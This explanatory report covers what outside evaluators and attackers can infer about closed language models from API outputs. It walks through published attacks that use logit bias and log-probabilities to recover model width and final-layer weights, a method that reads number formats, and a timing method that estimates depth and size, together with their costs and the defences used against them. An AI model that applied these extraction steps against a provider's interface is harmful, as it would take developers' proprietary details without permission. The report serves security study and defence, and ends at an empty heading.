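# What black-box query access reveals about unreleased AI models

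## What an evaluator sees and what a developer keeps secret

Black-box query access lets someone send inputs to an AI model and see its outputs, but not its weights (the numbers set by training), code or training data. Developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, often give this access to outside evaluators before releasing a new model to the public. These evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and independent organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), such evaluations are meant to find dangerous capabilities, ways round a model's safeguards and tendencies to behave unsafely, early enough for the findings to affect the decision to release.

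Black-box access lets an auditor see only a model's outputs, which, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), "can allay concerns about revealing trade secrets". But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta warned in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) that closed interfaces may give developers a false sense of security, because a model's outputs contain information about its internal design. How much an evaluator could learn depends on what the interface returns with each reply.

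### The path of a query

Suppose an evaluator sends the words "The capital of France is". A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vocabulary size varies by model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

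The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector on its own. The number of layers is the model's depth, and the length of each vector is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

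After the last layer, the model has one vector, h, that summarizes the text so far. It multiplies h by a matrix, W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives z = Wh, a list of raw scores called logits, one for each token that could come next. If h contains 4,096 numbers (the model's width) and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, then all 100,000 logits are computed from just 4,096 numbers. This leaves a statistical pattern in the logits, which researchers used in 2024 to recover the widths of several OpenAI models.

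A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … ]

If a toy vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Many interfaces also offer a temperature setting, which divides the logits before the exponentials are taken. At temperature 2, the probabilities flatten to about 51%, 31% and 19%.

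Finally, the system draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again for the next token. Anyone who reads only the text learns which token was drawn. The 100,000 scores stay on the developer's servers unless the interface returns some of them.

### Levels of access

The lowest level of access gives an evaluator only text. At the next level, the interface also reports the log-probability of each token it returns, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the toy example, the most likely token has a log-probability of about −0.41. Each log-probability is a precise measurement of the model's internal state, and an evaluator can collect millions of them.

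A less restricted interface lists the log-probabilities of the top few candidates and accepts a logit bias, a number that the user adds to the score of a chosen token. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts gives a range from −100 to 100, where the extremes ban a token or force it. Together, the two features reveal much more than either does alone, because a user can push any token into the visible top few, note its score, subtract the bias and repeat until the whole list of logits is known. Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned the full list directly, but OpenAI's let users bias up to 300 tokens at a time, which was enough to rebuild it.

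OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after learning of that work. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the chosen token and no longer accept logit biases. Support still varies by model. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that GPT-5.1 listed the top five candidates, while GPT-5.2 returned a server error whenever they asked for two or more. One of them later got twenty from GPT-5.4. Microsoft listed both log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for the o3 and o4-mini generation of reasoning models.

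Reasoning models also write out a reasoning trace, the working that precedes the answer, which developers usually hide. When OpenAI launched the first of its o1 models in September 2024, Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* pointed out that customers paid for the trace's tokens but could not see them. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers that covers GPT-5.5, customers can ask for a summary of the reasoning but still cannot get the original trace. Some evaluators do get the original.

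Every level of access also provides two further signals, token counts and response time. Developers report token counts because they charge by the token. A sample reply in OpenAI's guide lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were hidden reasoning. The customer therefore knows exactly how many tokens the hidden reasoning contains, and how many tokens the tokenizer split the prompt into. Response time increases with the length of the prompt and the size of the model. Any user can measure this delay, which Ellis and colleagues say "cannot easily be hidden". The 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues deliberately did not use timing, so its results understate what a determined user might learn by combining signals.

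Definitions of "black-box" access differ on which of these outputs an evaluator gets. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning traces as black-box access because they are text, but classify log-probabilities as "grey-box", meaning limited access to a model's inner workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also classifies sampling probabilities as grey-box. Security researchers, however, routinely call an attack black-box when it relies on log-probabilities. A developer and an evaluator who agree on "black-box access" may therefore have quite different interfaces in mind, and the difference matters a lot for protecting secrets.

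### What developers withhold

Secrecy about these matters is fairly new. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI published the depth and width of GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, along with the sources of the training data: 60% from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest from books and Wikipedia. In 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, data, training method and the amount of computing used. Google withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 the same year. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Carlini and colleagues explain that the models are expensive to train and are easier to attack when more is known about them.

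| What developers withhold | What a competitor could do with it |
|---|---|
| Width | Estimate the parameter count, and compare the sizes of a company's models |
| Depth | Complete that estimate, and copy the model's proportions |
| Parameter count | Work out what a reply costs to produce, and how much of an improvement came from size |
| Tokenizer | Infer which languages and kinds of text the developer collected |
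| Training data and cutoff | Copy the selection of data, and date the training run |
| Base model | Tell a costly new training run from further work on an old one |
| Reasoning traces | Train its own model on them |
| Rate of progress | Time its releases and its spending |

These secrets differ greatly in value. Ellis and colleagues note that width, depth and parameter count together determine a model's running cost, memory needs and capability. Knowing them does not enable a rival to build the model, however, and Carlini's team saw no immediate practical consequence even in recovering a model's entire last layer. Data and training methods are worth more. Charnock and colleagues single out how a company selects and filters its data as something competitors could replicate, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* calls the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual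 property in a commercial product. A tokenizer or a training cutoff (the date after which the training data holds little or nothing) matters mainly as a clue to that data and to the company's schedule.

Reasoning traces are a special case because the text itself is valuable. A competitor can use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, without having to infer anything.

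### From width to size

Parameter count is the figure that outsiders most want, and width is the one that researchers have recovered most exactly. A rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, connects them. For a dense transformer, one that uses all its parameters on every token,

parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width²

The 12 comes from adding up the matrices in each layer. The attention step has four matrices of width² numbers each. The feed-forward step expands the vector to four times its length and shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of 4 × width² numbers each and brings the total to 12 × width².

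GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the rule gives 12 × 96 × 12,288², or about 173.9 billion parameters. OpenAI's published figure is 175.0 billion. Part of the gap comes from the table that assigns a vector to each token, which the rule leaves out. The blog post *how does gpt 3 spend its 175b parameters* puts that table at under 1% of the parameters in the full GPT-3 but about 30% in the smallest version. For that smallest model, the rule gives 85 million parameters instead of the true 125 million.

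Newer designs change the constant only slightly. With the proportions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, the more detailed formula that Ellis and colleagues use gives 13 instead of 12.

The main weakness of estimating a model's size from its width is that an outsider has to guess the number of layers, which developers have a lot of freedom to choose. Kaplan and colleagues compared a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 with one that had 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The rule puts both between 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their prediction errors were within 3% of each other, although one was nearly three times as wide. An outsider who measured the first model's width and assumed it had 32 layers, like the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which had a similar width, would overestimate its size about fivefold.

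The total size of a mixture-of-experts model is even harder to estimate. Each layer contains many alternative feed-forward blocks, called "experts", and uses only a few of them for any one token. The number of experts can't be inferred from the width, so even a perfect measurement of the width doesn't determine the total size.

### Incidental disclosure and deliberate probing

A pre-release test is meant to reveal certain things, such as whether the model can help with a cyberattack, and the developer has agreed to disclose them whatever the result. Incidental disclosure is what the evaluator learns without looking for it. Someone who runs a thousand coding tasks will notice how fast the replies arrive, how many tokens each one uses, and perhaps that the model can answer questions about an election in March but not one in June. Charnock and colleagues raise a related worry, that evaluators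 who work for several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another.

Deliberate probing means choosing queries to extract secrets. The attack on OpenAI's models used random prompts and biased a few tokens at a time, working through the vocabulary. No question about safety would require such queries. The developer's servers also record them under the evaluator's account. Carlini and colleagues are sceptical about automatic detection of suspicious queries, since attackers have often got round such defences. But an institute that has signed a non-disclosure agreement and hopes to test the next model has much more to lose than an anonymous customer.

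Probing and incidental disclosure therefore need different remedies. Contracts and logs deal with probing but do little about incidental disclosure, because an evaluator cannot promise not to notice how long a reply took. The developer can only change what comes back with the reply. Some prompts fall in between, such as a quiz on obscure facts, which is a fair test of a model's knowledge but also indirectly measures its size.

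Whether any of this harms the developer depends on what a test reveals beyond what is already public or will be at release. On release day every customer can time the replies, count the tokens and ask about recent events, so the evaluator gets only a head start on such facts, and usually a short one. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Access to material that customers never receive, such as raw reasoning traces, checkpoints saved during training, or a version of the model without its safety training, creates lasting exposure, because what an evaluator learns from it can stay secret long after release.

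Four questions apply to every documented case in which someone inferred a fact about a model from its outputs. The first is what access the method needed, since a method that relies on logit bias is useless through an interface that does not accept it. The second is how much money and how many queries it took, and whether a bill of that size would have gone unnoticed in an ordinary test. The third is how accurate the answer was when someone could check it against the true figure. The fourth is how long the fact would have stayed secret anyway.

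## Recovering the width of OpenAI's models in 2024

In March 2024, two research teams independently published almost the same method for measuring the width of a commercial language model from its replies. Carlini and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested it on five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and Finlayson and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested it on one.

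On the web page that accompanied their paper, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had found the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the interfaces through which companies sell access to their models. They had a working version in November and began warning companies in December. Finlayson's team collected its data between 1 and 19 February 2024, about two weeks before OpenAI changed its interface.

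### Why outputs give away the width

A model's logits are the product Wh, so every list of logits is a sum of W's columns, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of h. The number of columns equals the model's width, so a model with a width of 4,096 cannot produce most lists of 100,000 logits, whatever the prompt.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a width of 2, in which the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts produce three hidden vectors and three lists of logits:

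| Prompt | Hidden vector h | Logits Wh |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 3, 1) |
| Second | (1, 3) | (1, 3, 4, −2) |
| Third | (3, −1) | (3, −1, 2, 4) |

An outsider sees only the last column of the table. But anyone can check that the third list is twice the first minus the second:

2 × (2, 1, 3, 1) − (1, 3, 4, −2) = (3, −1, 2, 4)

The third prompt has added nothing new, and more prompts wouldn't either. Two lists are enough to build every output this model can produce, so the outsider knows its width is 2 without seeing W or any hidden vector.

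The same reasoning works at full scale. Suppose the outsider sends n prompts to a model of width d and makes the resulting lists of logits the columns of a matrix, Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the n hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others. A product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors, and W has only d columns, so the rank of Q is at most d. It equals d if W and H both have rank d, which requires at least d prompts.

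In practice, the outsider keeps adding prompts until the rank stops rising. The outsider doesn't need all 100,000 logits for each prompt, because any selection of tokens larger than the width almost always gives the same rank. Finding the width therefore takes far fewer queries than recovering the whole of W.

### Counting dimensions in noisy data

Real logits contain rounding errors, so the third list in the toy example would only approximately match the mixture of the other two, and a strict count of independent columns would be too high. Both teams therefore computed singular values. A singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors spreads out, and the singular values measure the spread along each direction.

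The singular values of the three toy lists are 6.71, 5.48 and 0. If every logit is off by about 0.01, the last value becomes roughly 0.01, which is still hundreds of times smaller than 5.48. Carlini and colleagues take the width to be the position of the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values.

The researchers first tested the method on six open models whose widths are public. For Pythia 1.4B, the number of large singular values grew with the number of prompts until it reached the model's width of 2,048, and then stopped growing. The estimate differed from the true width by at most one for five of the six models, including Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192. Storing the weights of a smaller LLaMA model in 8 or 4 bits, a common way to save memory, did not change the estimate.

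The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the method gave 757 instead of 768. The team inspected the model and found that its hidden vectors used only 757 directions at ordinary precision. At higher precision all 768 appeared, but about a dozen were very weak. The method therefore measures the width a model uses, which can be slightly less than the width its designers chose.

### From five log-probabilities to a full list of logits

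Commercial interfaces hindered this method because they returned log-probabilities instead of logits, and OpenAI's returned them only for the five most likely tokens.

A log-probability is a logit minus a constant, the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. The constant changes from prompt to prompt but is the same for every token in one list. Finlayson and colleagues remove it by subtracting each list's average from every number in the list. The first toy list, (2, 1, 3, 1), has log-probabilities of about −1.49, −2.49, −0.49 and −2.49. Their average is −1.74, and subtracting it leaves 0.25, −0.75, 1.25 and −0.75. Subtracting the original logits' average, 1.75, from each logit gives the same four numbers. The three toy lists still span two dimensions after this step.

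Logit bias gets round the limit on the number of tokens. Suppose the toy interface reports only the top two. For the first prompt, token 3 has the highest logit, and the user wants to know the logit of token 4, which is not on the list. Adding a bias of 10 to token 4 pushes it to the top, and the interface now reports −0.0005 for token 4 and −8.0005 for token 3. The difference is 8. After subtracting the bias of 10, the user knows that token 4's logit is 2 below token 3's. In symbols, with R for the reference token (here token 3), B for the bias and y for the reported log-probabilities,

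z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B

The unknown constant is part of both y(i) and y(R), so it cancels.

With five reported tokens, each query can compare four new tokens with the reference, so a full list of 100,000 logits takes 25,000 queries. Both teams also derived a formula that measures five new tokens at a time, but it did worse in practice because, with a large bias, it subtracts nearly equal numbers and loses most of their digits. Carlini's team also reduced the number of queries by using the bias to make the model repeat one token, so that a single reply gave measurements at several positions.

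Finlayson's team also found that OpenAI's servers gave slightly different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They assumed that each answer came from one of a few versions of the output. To identify the version, they left two tokens unbiased in every query and measured the gap between them, which left room for only three new tokens per query. They estimated that, with four versions, one full list would take 133,000 queries.

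### What the two teams found

Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact width of all five models, and OpenAI confirmed the figures.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
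| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Ada and Babbage were small models from the GPT-3 family. OpenAI had never confirmed their sizes, but in 2020 it published the dimensions of eight GPT-3 models, and the two widths match those with about 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The widths are enough to identify the sizes only because the 2020 list also gives each model's depth.

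These sums are small for a company or a government institute, but the number of queries would be harder to hide. The team estimates that recovering the width takes under 2 million queries for Ada and under 40 million for either GPT-3.5 model. Sending 40 million queries in a week would mean averaging 66 per second.

The team also copied the entire final layer of both Ada and Babbage, for a total of $16. After they aligned each copy with the original, the typical error per weight was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in their tests on open models.

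OpenAI asked the team not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they agreed. They also chose not to copy the final layers of those models or of babbage-002, and they deleted the data they had collected. They published the widths of the other three models because OpenAI had since retired them.

Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width and put the cost at less than $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of outputs and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They treat this as an upper limit on the width, because a corrupted reply can add a dimension but not remove one. If 504 replies were faulty, a model 4,096 wide would appear to be 4,600 wide. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two.

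The last step is weak because model widths are not always powers of two. Carlini's team found a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, and two of Meta's LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the raw measurement without assuming any corrupted replies. OpenAI confirmed the widths of two other versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, but only in private, so the published evidence doesn't settle which width is correct.

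The guess about the model's size is even less certain. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and Finlayson and colleagues thought GPT-3.5-turbo likely used a similar number for each token. This assumes a typical number of layers, and they noted that a mixture-of-experts model could have many more parameters in total.

### What the final layer does not give

Carlini and colleagues proved that no set of queries can recover the final layer W exactly, because infinitely many pairs of a matrix and hidden vectors produce the same logits. In the toy example, an outsider could use the first two lists of logits as the columns of a different matrix and take the three hidden vectors to be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). The logits would be exactly the same.

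In theory, an outsider can narrow the choice. Models rescale each hidden vector to a standard length shortly before the final layer, so all their logits lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse, and the shape of the ellipse determines W up to a rotation. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2026), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found this infeasible for models of commercial size, because the number of queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the width and the computing time grows as the sixth power of the width. They tested a model with a width of 64. A width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much computing time.

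The method cannot recover any layer before the last one. It works because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication. Every earlier layer also contains non-linear steps, and even one such step breaks the derivation. The method therefore gives no information about the model's depth, its attention and feed-forward weights, its training data or how the developer trained it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final layer holds about 6% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues answered "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could extend to a whole model.

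Two common ways of rescaling the hidden vector leave slightly different traces in the singular values, and Carlini's team could tell which one Ada and Babbage used. The team could not do this for GPT-3.5 because it had already deleted the data. A model can also be identified by the space of its possible outputs, and Finlayson and colleagues proposed using that space to classify updates.

### Disclosure and the companies' response

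Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that were not, then waited the customary 90 days. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic's interface needed no change because it had never accepted logit biases.

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias, but customers use it to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of banned tokens, or refusing any request that combines it with log-probabilities. A developer could also disguise the model's width by padding its final layer with extra dimensions that barely affect the predictions. When the team tried this on GPT-2 Small, the model's width appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768.

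Finlayson and colleagues saw no need for companies to change anything. They thought customers benefit from being able to check whether a model has changed, and that competitors cannot use its width to improve their own models. This is a fair point about width, but it is less reassuring about the interface, because the same access also made it cheaper to collect full outputs for distillation, although Finlayson's group regarded that as an existing threat.

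OpenAI kept both features but stopped logit bias from affecting the reported log-probabilities. In a thread on its developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user noticed that a bias still changed which tokens the model wrote but, since 3 March, no longer changed the log-probabilities it reported. This meant that a bias could no longer push a token into the visible list.

After this change, the attack still worked but needed more queries. At temperature 0, a model always writes the token with the highest logit, so a user can raise the bias on token 4 until it replaces token 3. In the toy example this happens at a bias of 2, which is the gap between their logits. Carlini's team needed about ten queries per logit to find this bias by repeated halving. By adjusting many tokens at once, they reduced this to 3.7, compared with 0.25 before the change. They also calculated, under simplifying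 assumptions, that any method would need at least about half of those 3.7 queries.

Tighter limits on logit bias would not have been enough either. Suppose an interface reports only the top token's log-probability and allows a single bias value, −1. Applying it to token 1 in the toy example raises the top token's log-probability from −0.49 to −0.34, which is enough to calculate that token 1 had a probability of 22%.

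Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding errors reveal even the constant that the 2024 methods could not recover. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so a carefully chosen bias can change which of two tokens a model picks at one size of logit but not at another. They recovered the output layer of a small open model with a width of 64, again up to a change of coordinates, using only the tokens the model chose. The method needs logit bias, stable logits and a model that always picks its top token. Subtracting the highest logit from every logit before adding the bias removed the leak in their tests.

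In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) point out that if fresh random noise is added to the logits on each query, an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the answers until the noise cancels out. About 40 repetitions were enough in their experiments. They propose noise that depends on the prompt and a secret key, so that repeating a prompt returns the same error. Before adding the noise, they stretch the logits to protect their order. The combined defense withstood all the attacks they tried and kept the quality of the text high.

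Most companies have returned less information. OpenAI still documents logit bias, but a forum user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* noted that its reasoning models had not offered log-probabilities since o1-preview. Some later models do return them when the user turns reasoning off. On Google's forum, a reply in *We need a logit_bias parameter* treated logit bias as a feature request for a future version of the Gemini interface. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that log-probabilities had stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1, and then for 2.5. These restrictions block the 2024 methods, though Ellis and colleagues have since estimated widths from a single log-probability per token.

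### Reading the number format from 20 log-probabilities

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, showed that 20 log-probabilities from one query are enough to tell which number format a model uses for its logits. The method does not need logit bias. Developers choose between formats to trade accuracy against speed and memory. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 uses 16 and can represent only 65,536 different values. Near 1, these values are about 0.008 apart.

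Suppose logits were stored in a format that allowed only multiples of 0.25. The model subtracts the same constant from every logit to get log-probabilities, so the reported values might be −1.09, −1.59 and −2.34, which are not multiples of 0.25. But the gaps between them, 0.5 and 0.75, still are. Adding 0.09 to all three values gives −1, −1.5 and −2.25, which the format can store.

The real method searches for such a constant. For BF16, the first log-probability leaves at most 65,536 candidates, one for each value the format can store. Each further log-probability rules out the candidates that would put its logit between two storable values. If any candidate survives all 20 log-probabilities, the logits were almost certainly in that format or a coarser one, because finer numbers would rarely all fall on storable values by chance. The program tries the coarsest formats first, reports FP32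 if none of them fits, and finishes in milliseconds.

The method indicated FP32 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with at least 97% agreement across 100 prompts for every model tested. Neither OpenAI nor Google has confirmed the results, which concern only the logits. The rest of a model may use other formats, and any 32-bit adjustment to the logits before the last step would make a BF16 model look like an FP32 one. In tests where the correct format was known, the method confused two 8-bit formats 11% of the time.

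Number format is a minor secret, and the log-probabilities cannot show whether OpenAI switched to BF16 because of a new base design, newer chips, or something else. A developer can defeat the method by adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities it reports, or block it completely by reporting only the chosen token. OpenAI's changes of March 2024 did nothing to stop the method and may have made it easier. At about the same time, users in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* noticed that the interface had begun to list the top 20 tokens instead of the top five.

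## Estimating width, depth and size through restricted interfaces in 2026

The 2024 methods for measuring a model's width relied on logit bias, which most companies have since restricted or removed. Ellis and colleagues asked what an outsider could still learn if the interface reported only the log-probability of each token the model generates. Their method, NightVision, combines these log-probabilities with response times to estimate width, depth and parameter count. They tested it on open models, whose dimensions are public, but not on any commercial service.

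### Measuring width from sampled tokens

Like the 2024 methods, NightVision finds the width from the rank of a table of logits, with one row per prompt and one column per token. The table is hard to fill without logit bias, which let outsiders reveal the log-probability of any token they chose. Without it, they see a token's log-probability only when the model writes that token.

The method therefore keeps sending each prompt until a large set of tokens has appeared under all the prompts. Some gaps always remain, so the program repeatedly drops the prompt or token with the largest share of gaps until none are left. Suppose prompt A has produced tokens 1, 2 and 4, prompt B tokens 1, 3 and 4, and prompt C tokens 1, 2 and 4. Dropping token 3 and then prompt B leaves a full table with two prompts and three tokens.

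The method requires prompts after which no single next token is likely. Ordinary prompts don't work, because a model given "The capital of France is" will output "Paris" nearly every time. Strings of five random characters from sets such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols worked well. The search starts with random strings, then changes the best one a character at a time, and keeps the 20,000 strings whose most likely next token has the lowest probability.

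The team also set the temperature to 2, which flattens the probabilities further. For one good prompt, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability at temperature 1 and 14% at temperature 2. For a more predictable prompt, the figures were 95% and 34%, so the choice of prompt matters more than the temperature.

The last step is to estimate the width from the table's singular values, or spectrum. In the 2024 attack, the spectrum dropped sharply at the width, but NightVision's table is smaller and noisier, so its spectrum slopes down gradually. The program identifies the stretch of the curve where the slope changes, picks the sharpest bend within it, and rounds up to a multiple of 128, because designers nearly always choose such widths. For OLMo 3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, the stretch ran from 3,585 to 4,730.

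### Why the number of samples grows so fast

Suppose a model has 100,000 tokens and every prompt makes them all equally likely. After 100,000 samples from one prompt, any given token has a 63% chance of having appeared. The chance that it has appeared under both of two prompts is 40%. Under all of 20 prompts it is about 0.01%, which leaves only about ten tokens in common. In general, with V tokens, D prompts and N samples per prompt,

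expected tokens in common = V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^N]^D

Estimating a width of 4,096 requires at least 4,096 prompts and 4,096 common tokens. By this formula, that takes about 716,000 samples per prompt, or 2.9 billion in total. For a model as wide as GPT-3, at 12,288, the total is about 10.7 billion. Real prompts never make all tokens equally likely, so the rarest tokens take longer to appear, although dropping the prompts that need the most samples reduces the total somewhat.

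In its largest runs, the team drew a million samples from each of 20,000 prompts, or 20 billion calls to the model. Even this was too few for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The program looked for the bend between 1,655 and 3,077, below the model's true width of 4,096. When the table is too small, the method can only give a lower limit on the width, and an outsider would have to keep paying for samples to see whether the estimate was still rising.

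### The price of 200 billion tokens

Ellis and colleagues found that models with billions of parameters required more than 200 billion tokens. The median was about 400 billion, and the largest runs used about 800 billion. At $10 per million tokens, 200 billion tokens would cost $2 million, the median about $4 million, and the largest runs about $8 million.

The actual cost could be lower, because nearly all of these tokens are input, which companies usually sell for less than output. The largest runs used about 40 tokens per call, of which about 31 were the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each request) and one was output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4.1 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. At those rates, 200 billion tokens would cost about $645,000.

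A small change to the interface can raise the price again. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had begun requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. NightVision can use only the first of the 16, since each later token follows a different text. The rule would multiply the cost of each call by about 2.4. OpenAI did not apply the rule to its own interface.

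Ellis and colleagues estimate that NightVision costs 12 to 190 times as much as the 2024 attack by Carlini and colleagues. Their comparison favors NightVision because they assume the older attack measures every token in the vocabulary, when it only needs to measure slightly more tokens than the model's width. Carlini's team estimated that the attack would take fewer than 40 million queries for either GPT-3.5 model. A budget of 200 billion tokens allows about 5 billion queries, at least 125 times as many.

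### From response time to depth and size

The second stage uses the time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the reply. According to *Mirage* (2026), a paper on timing leaks in model servers, this delay consists mostly of queueing and "prefill", when the model processes the whole prompt at once. The model then writes the remaining tokens one at a time.

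NightVision sends long prompts and asks for a single token, so that prefill takes up nearly all of the delay. In each layer, the attention step compares every token with the tokens before it, so its work grows with the square of the prompt's length, multiplied by the width. The rest of the layer's work grows only in proportion to the length. For a long enough prompt, attention dominates and

time ≈ β × depth × length² × width + α

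β reflects the speed of the hardware and software, and α is a fixed overhead. The team found both by timing open models with known dimensions. It sent 100 requests at each of 24 prompt lengths, discarded the most extreme times, and used the longer prompts for the fit. For Llama 3.1 8B, the team's rule for choosing lengths gives prompts of roughly 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Suppose the target and a 32-layer reference model both have a width of 4,096 and run on the same hardware. If the part of the delay that grows with the square of the prompt length is 1.5 times as large for the target, the target has 48 layers. The formula for a Llama-style model then gives 13 × 48 × 4,096², or about 10.5 billion parameters, plus those in the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back.

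Timing gives only the product of depth and width, so an error in the first stage's width estimate also makes the depth and size estimates wrong. If the first stage had put the target's width at 3,072, the estimated depth would have been 64 layers and the estimated size 7.9 billion parameters, which is a quarter too low.

Mixture-of-experts models cause a bigger problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048. Even if both figures are estimated exactly, the formula's standard proportions give 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to the 3.4 billion the model uses for each token but only about a tenth of its 30.5 billion total.

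More measurements barely improved the accuracy of the timing stage, so the team set aside 10 million tokens for it, which would cost $100 at $10 per million. An outsider who could not afford the first stage could still run the timing stage and roughly estimate the product of depth and width, provided the value of β was right.

### Accuracy on 32 open models

The 32 test models came from five developers and ranged from 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The team had tuned the method on seven other models.

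| Estimate | Models | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Width | All 32 | 23% |
| Width | Mixture-of-experts models only | 9% |
| Depth and parameter count, with the true width supplied | Above 3 billion parameters | About 53% |
| Width, depth and parameter count, with the width estimated | Larger models, from 4 to 30 billion parameters | About 40%, 25% and 65% |

The width estimate was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12, while the other 20 had larger errors. The worst estimates, all for dense models, were off by 49% to 64%. The team suspects that mixture-of-experts models did better because each token passes through only a few experts, so fewer samples are needed to fill out the spectrum.

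The 53% error for depth and size understates the error in practice, because the team supplied the true width. An outsider would have to use the width estimated in the first stage, and in that test the mean error in parameter count was about 65%. Even a 53% error is large. If NightVision estimated that a model had 100 billion parameters, the true figure could be anywhere from 65 billion to 213 billion.

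The team's program also looked up each model's layer proportions in a registry where it could, and otherwise assumed those of Llama 3 8B. A secret model's proportions would not be in the registry, so the program would have to use the Llama 3 8B ones.

The estimates for some models were much more accurate than average. For Qwen2.5-7B, the depth estimate was off by about 16% and the parameter count by 14%. For models below 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100%, probably because attention no longer dominates the delay. Estimates were also poor for two of IBM's Granite models because they accept only 4,096 tokens, too few for attention to dominate.

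The formula also depends on the design of the attention step. In some layers, the Qwen3.5 models use a version of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to the prompt's length, so they needed a separate fit. An outsider who didn't know about this design would count too few layers. No model in the test was wider than 4,096, a third of the width of GPT-3, which was released in 2020, so the results are weak evidence of how NightVision would perform on the largest commercial models.

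### What commercial servers would change

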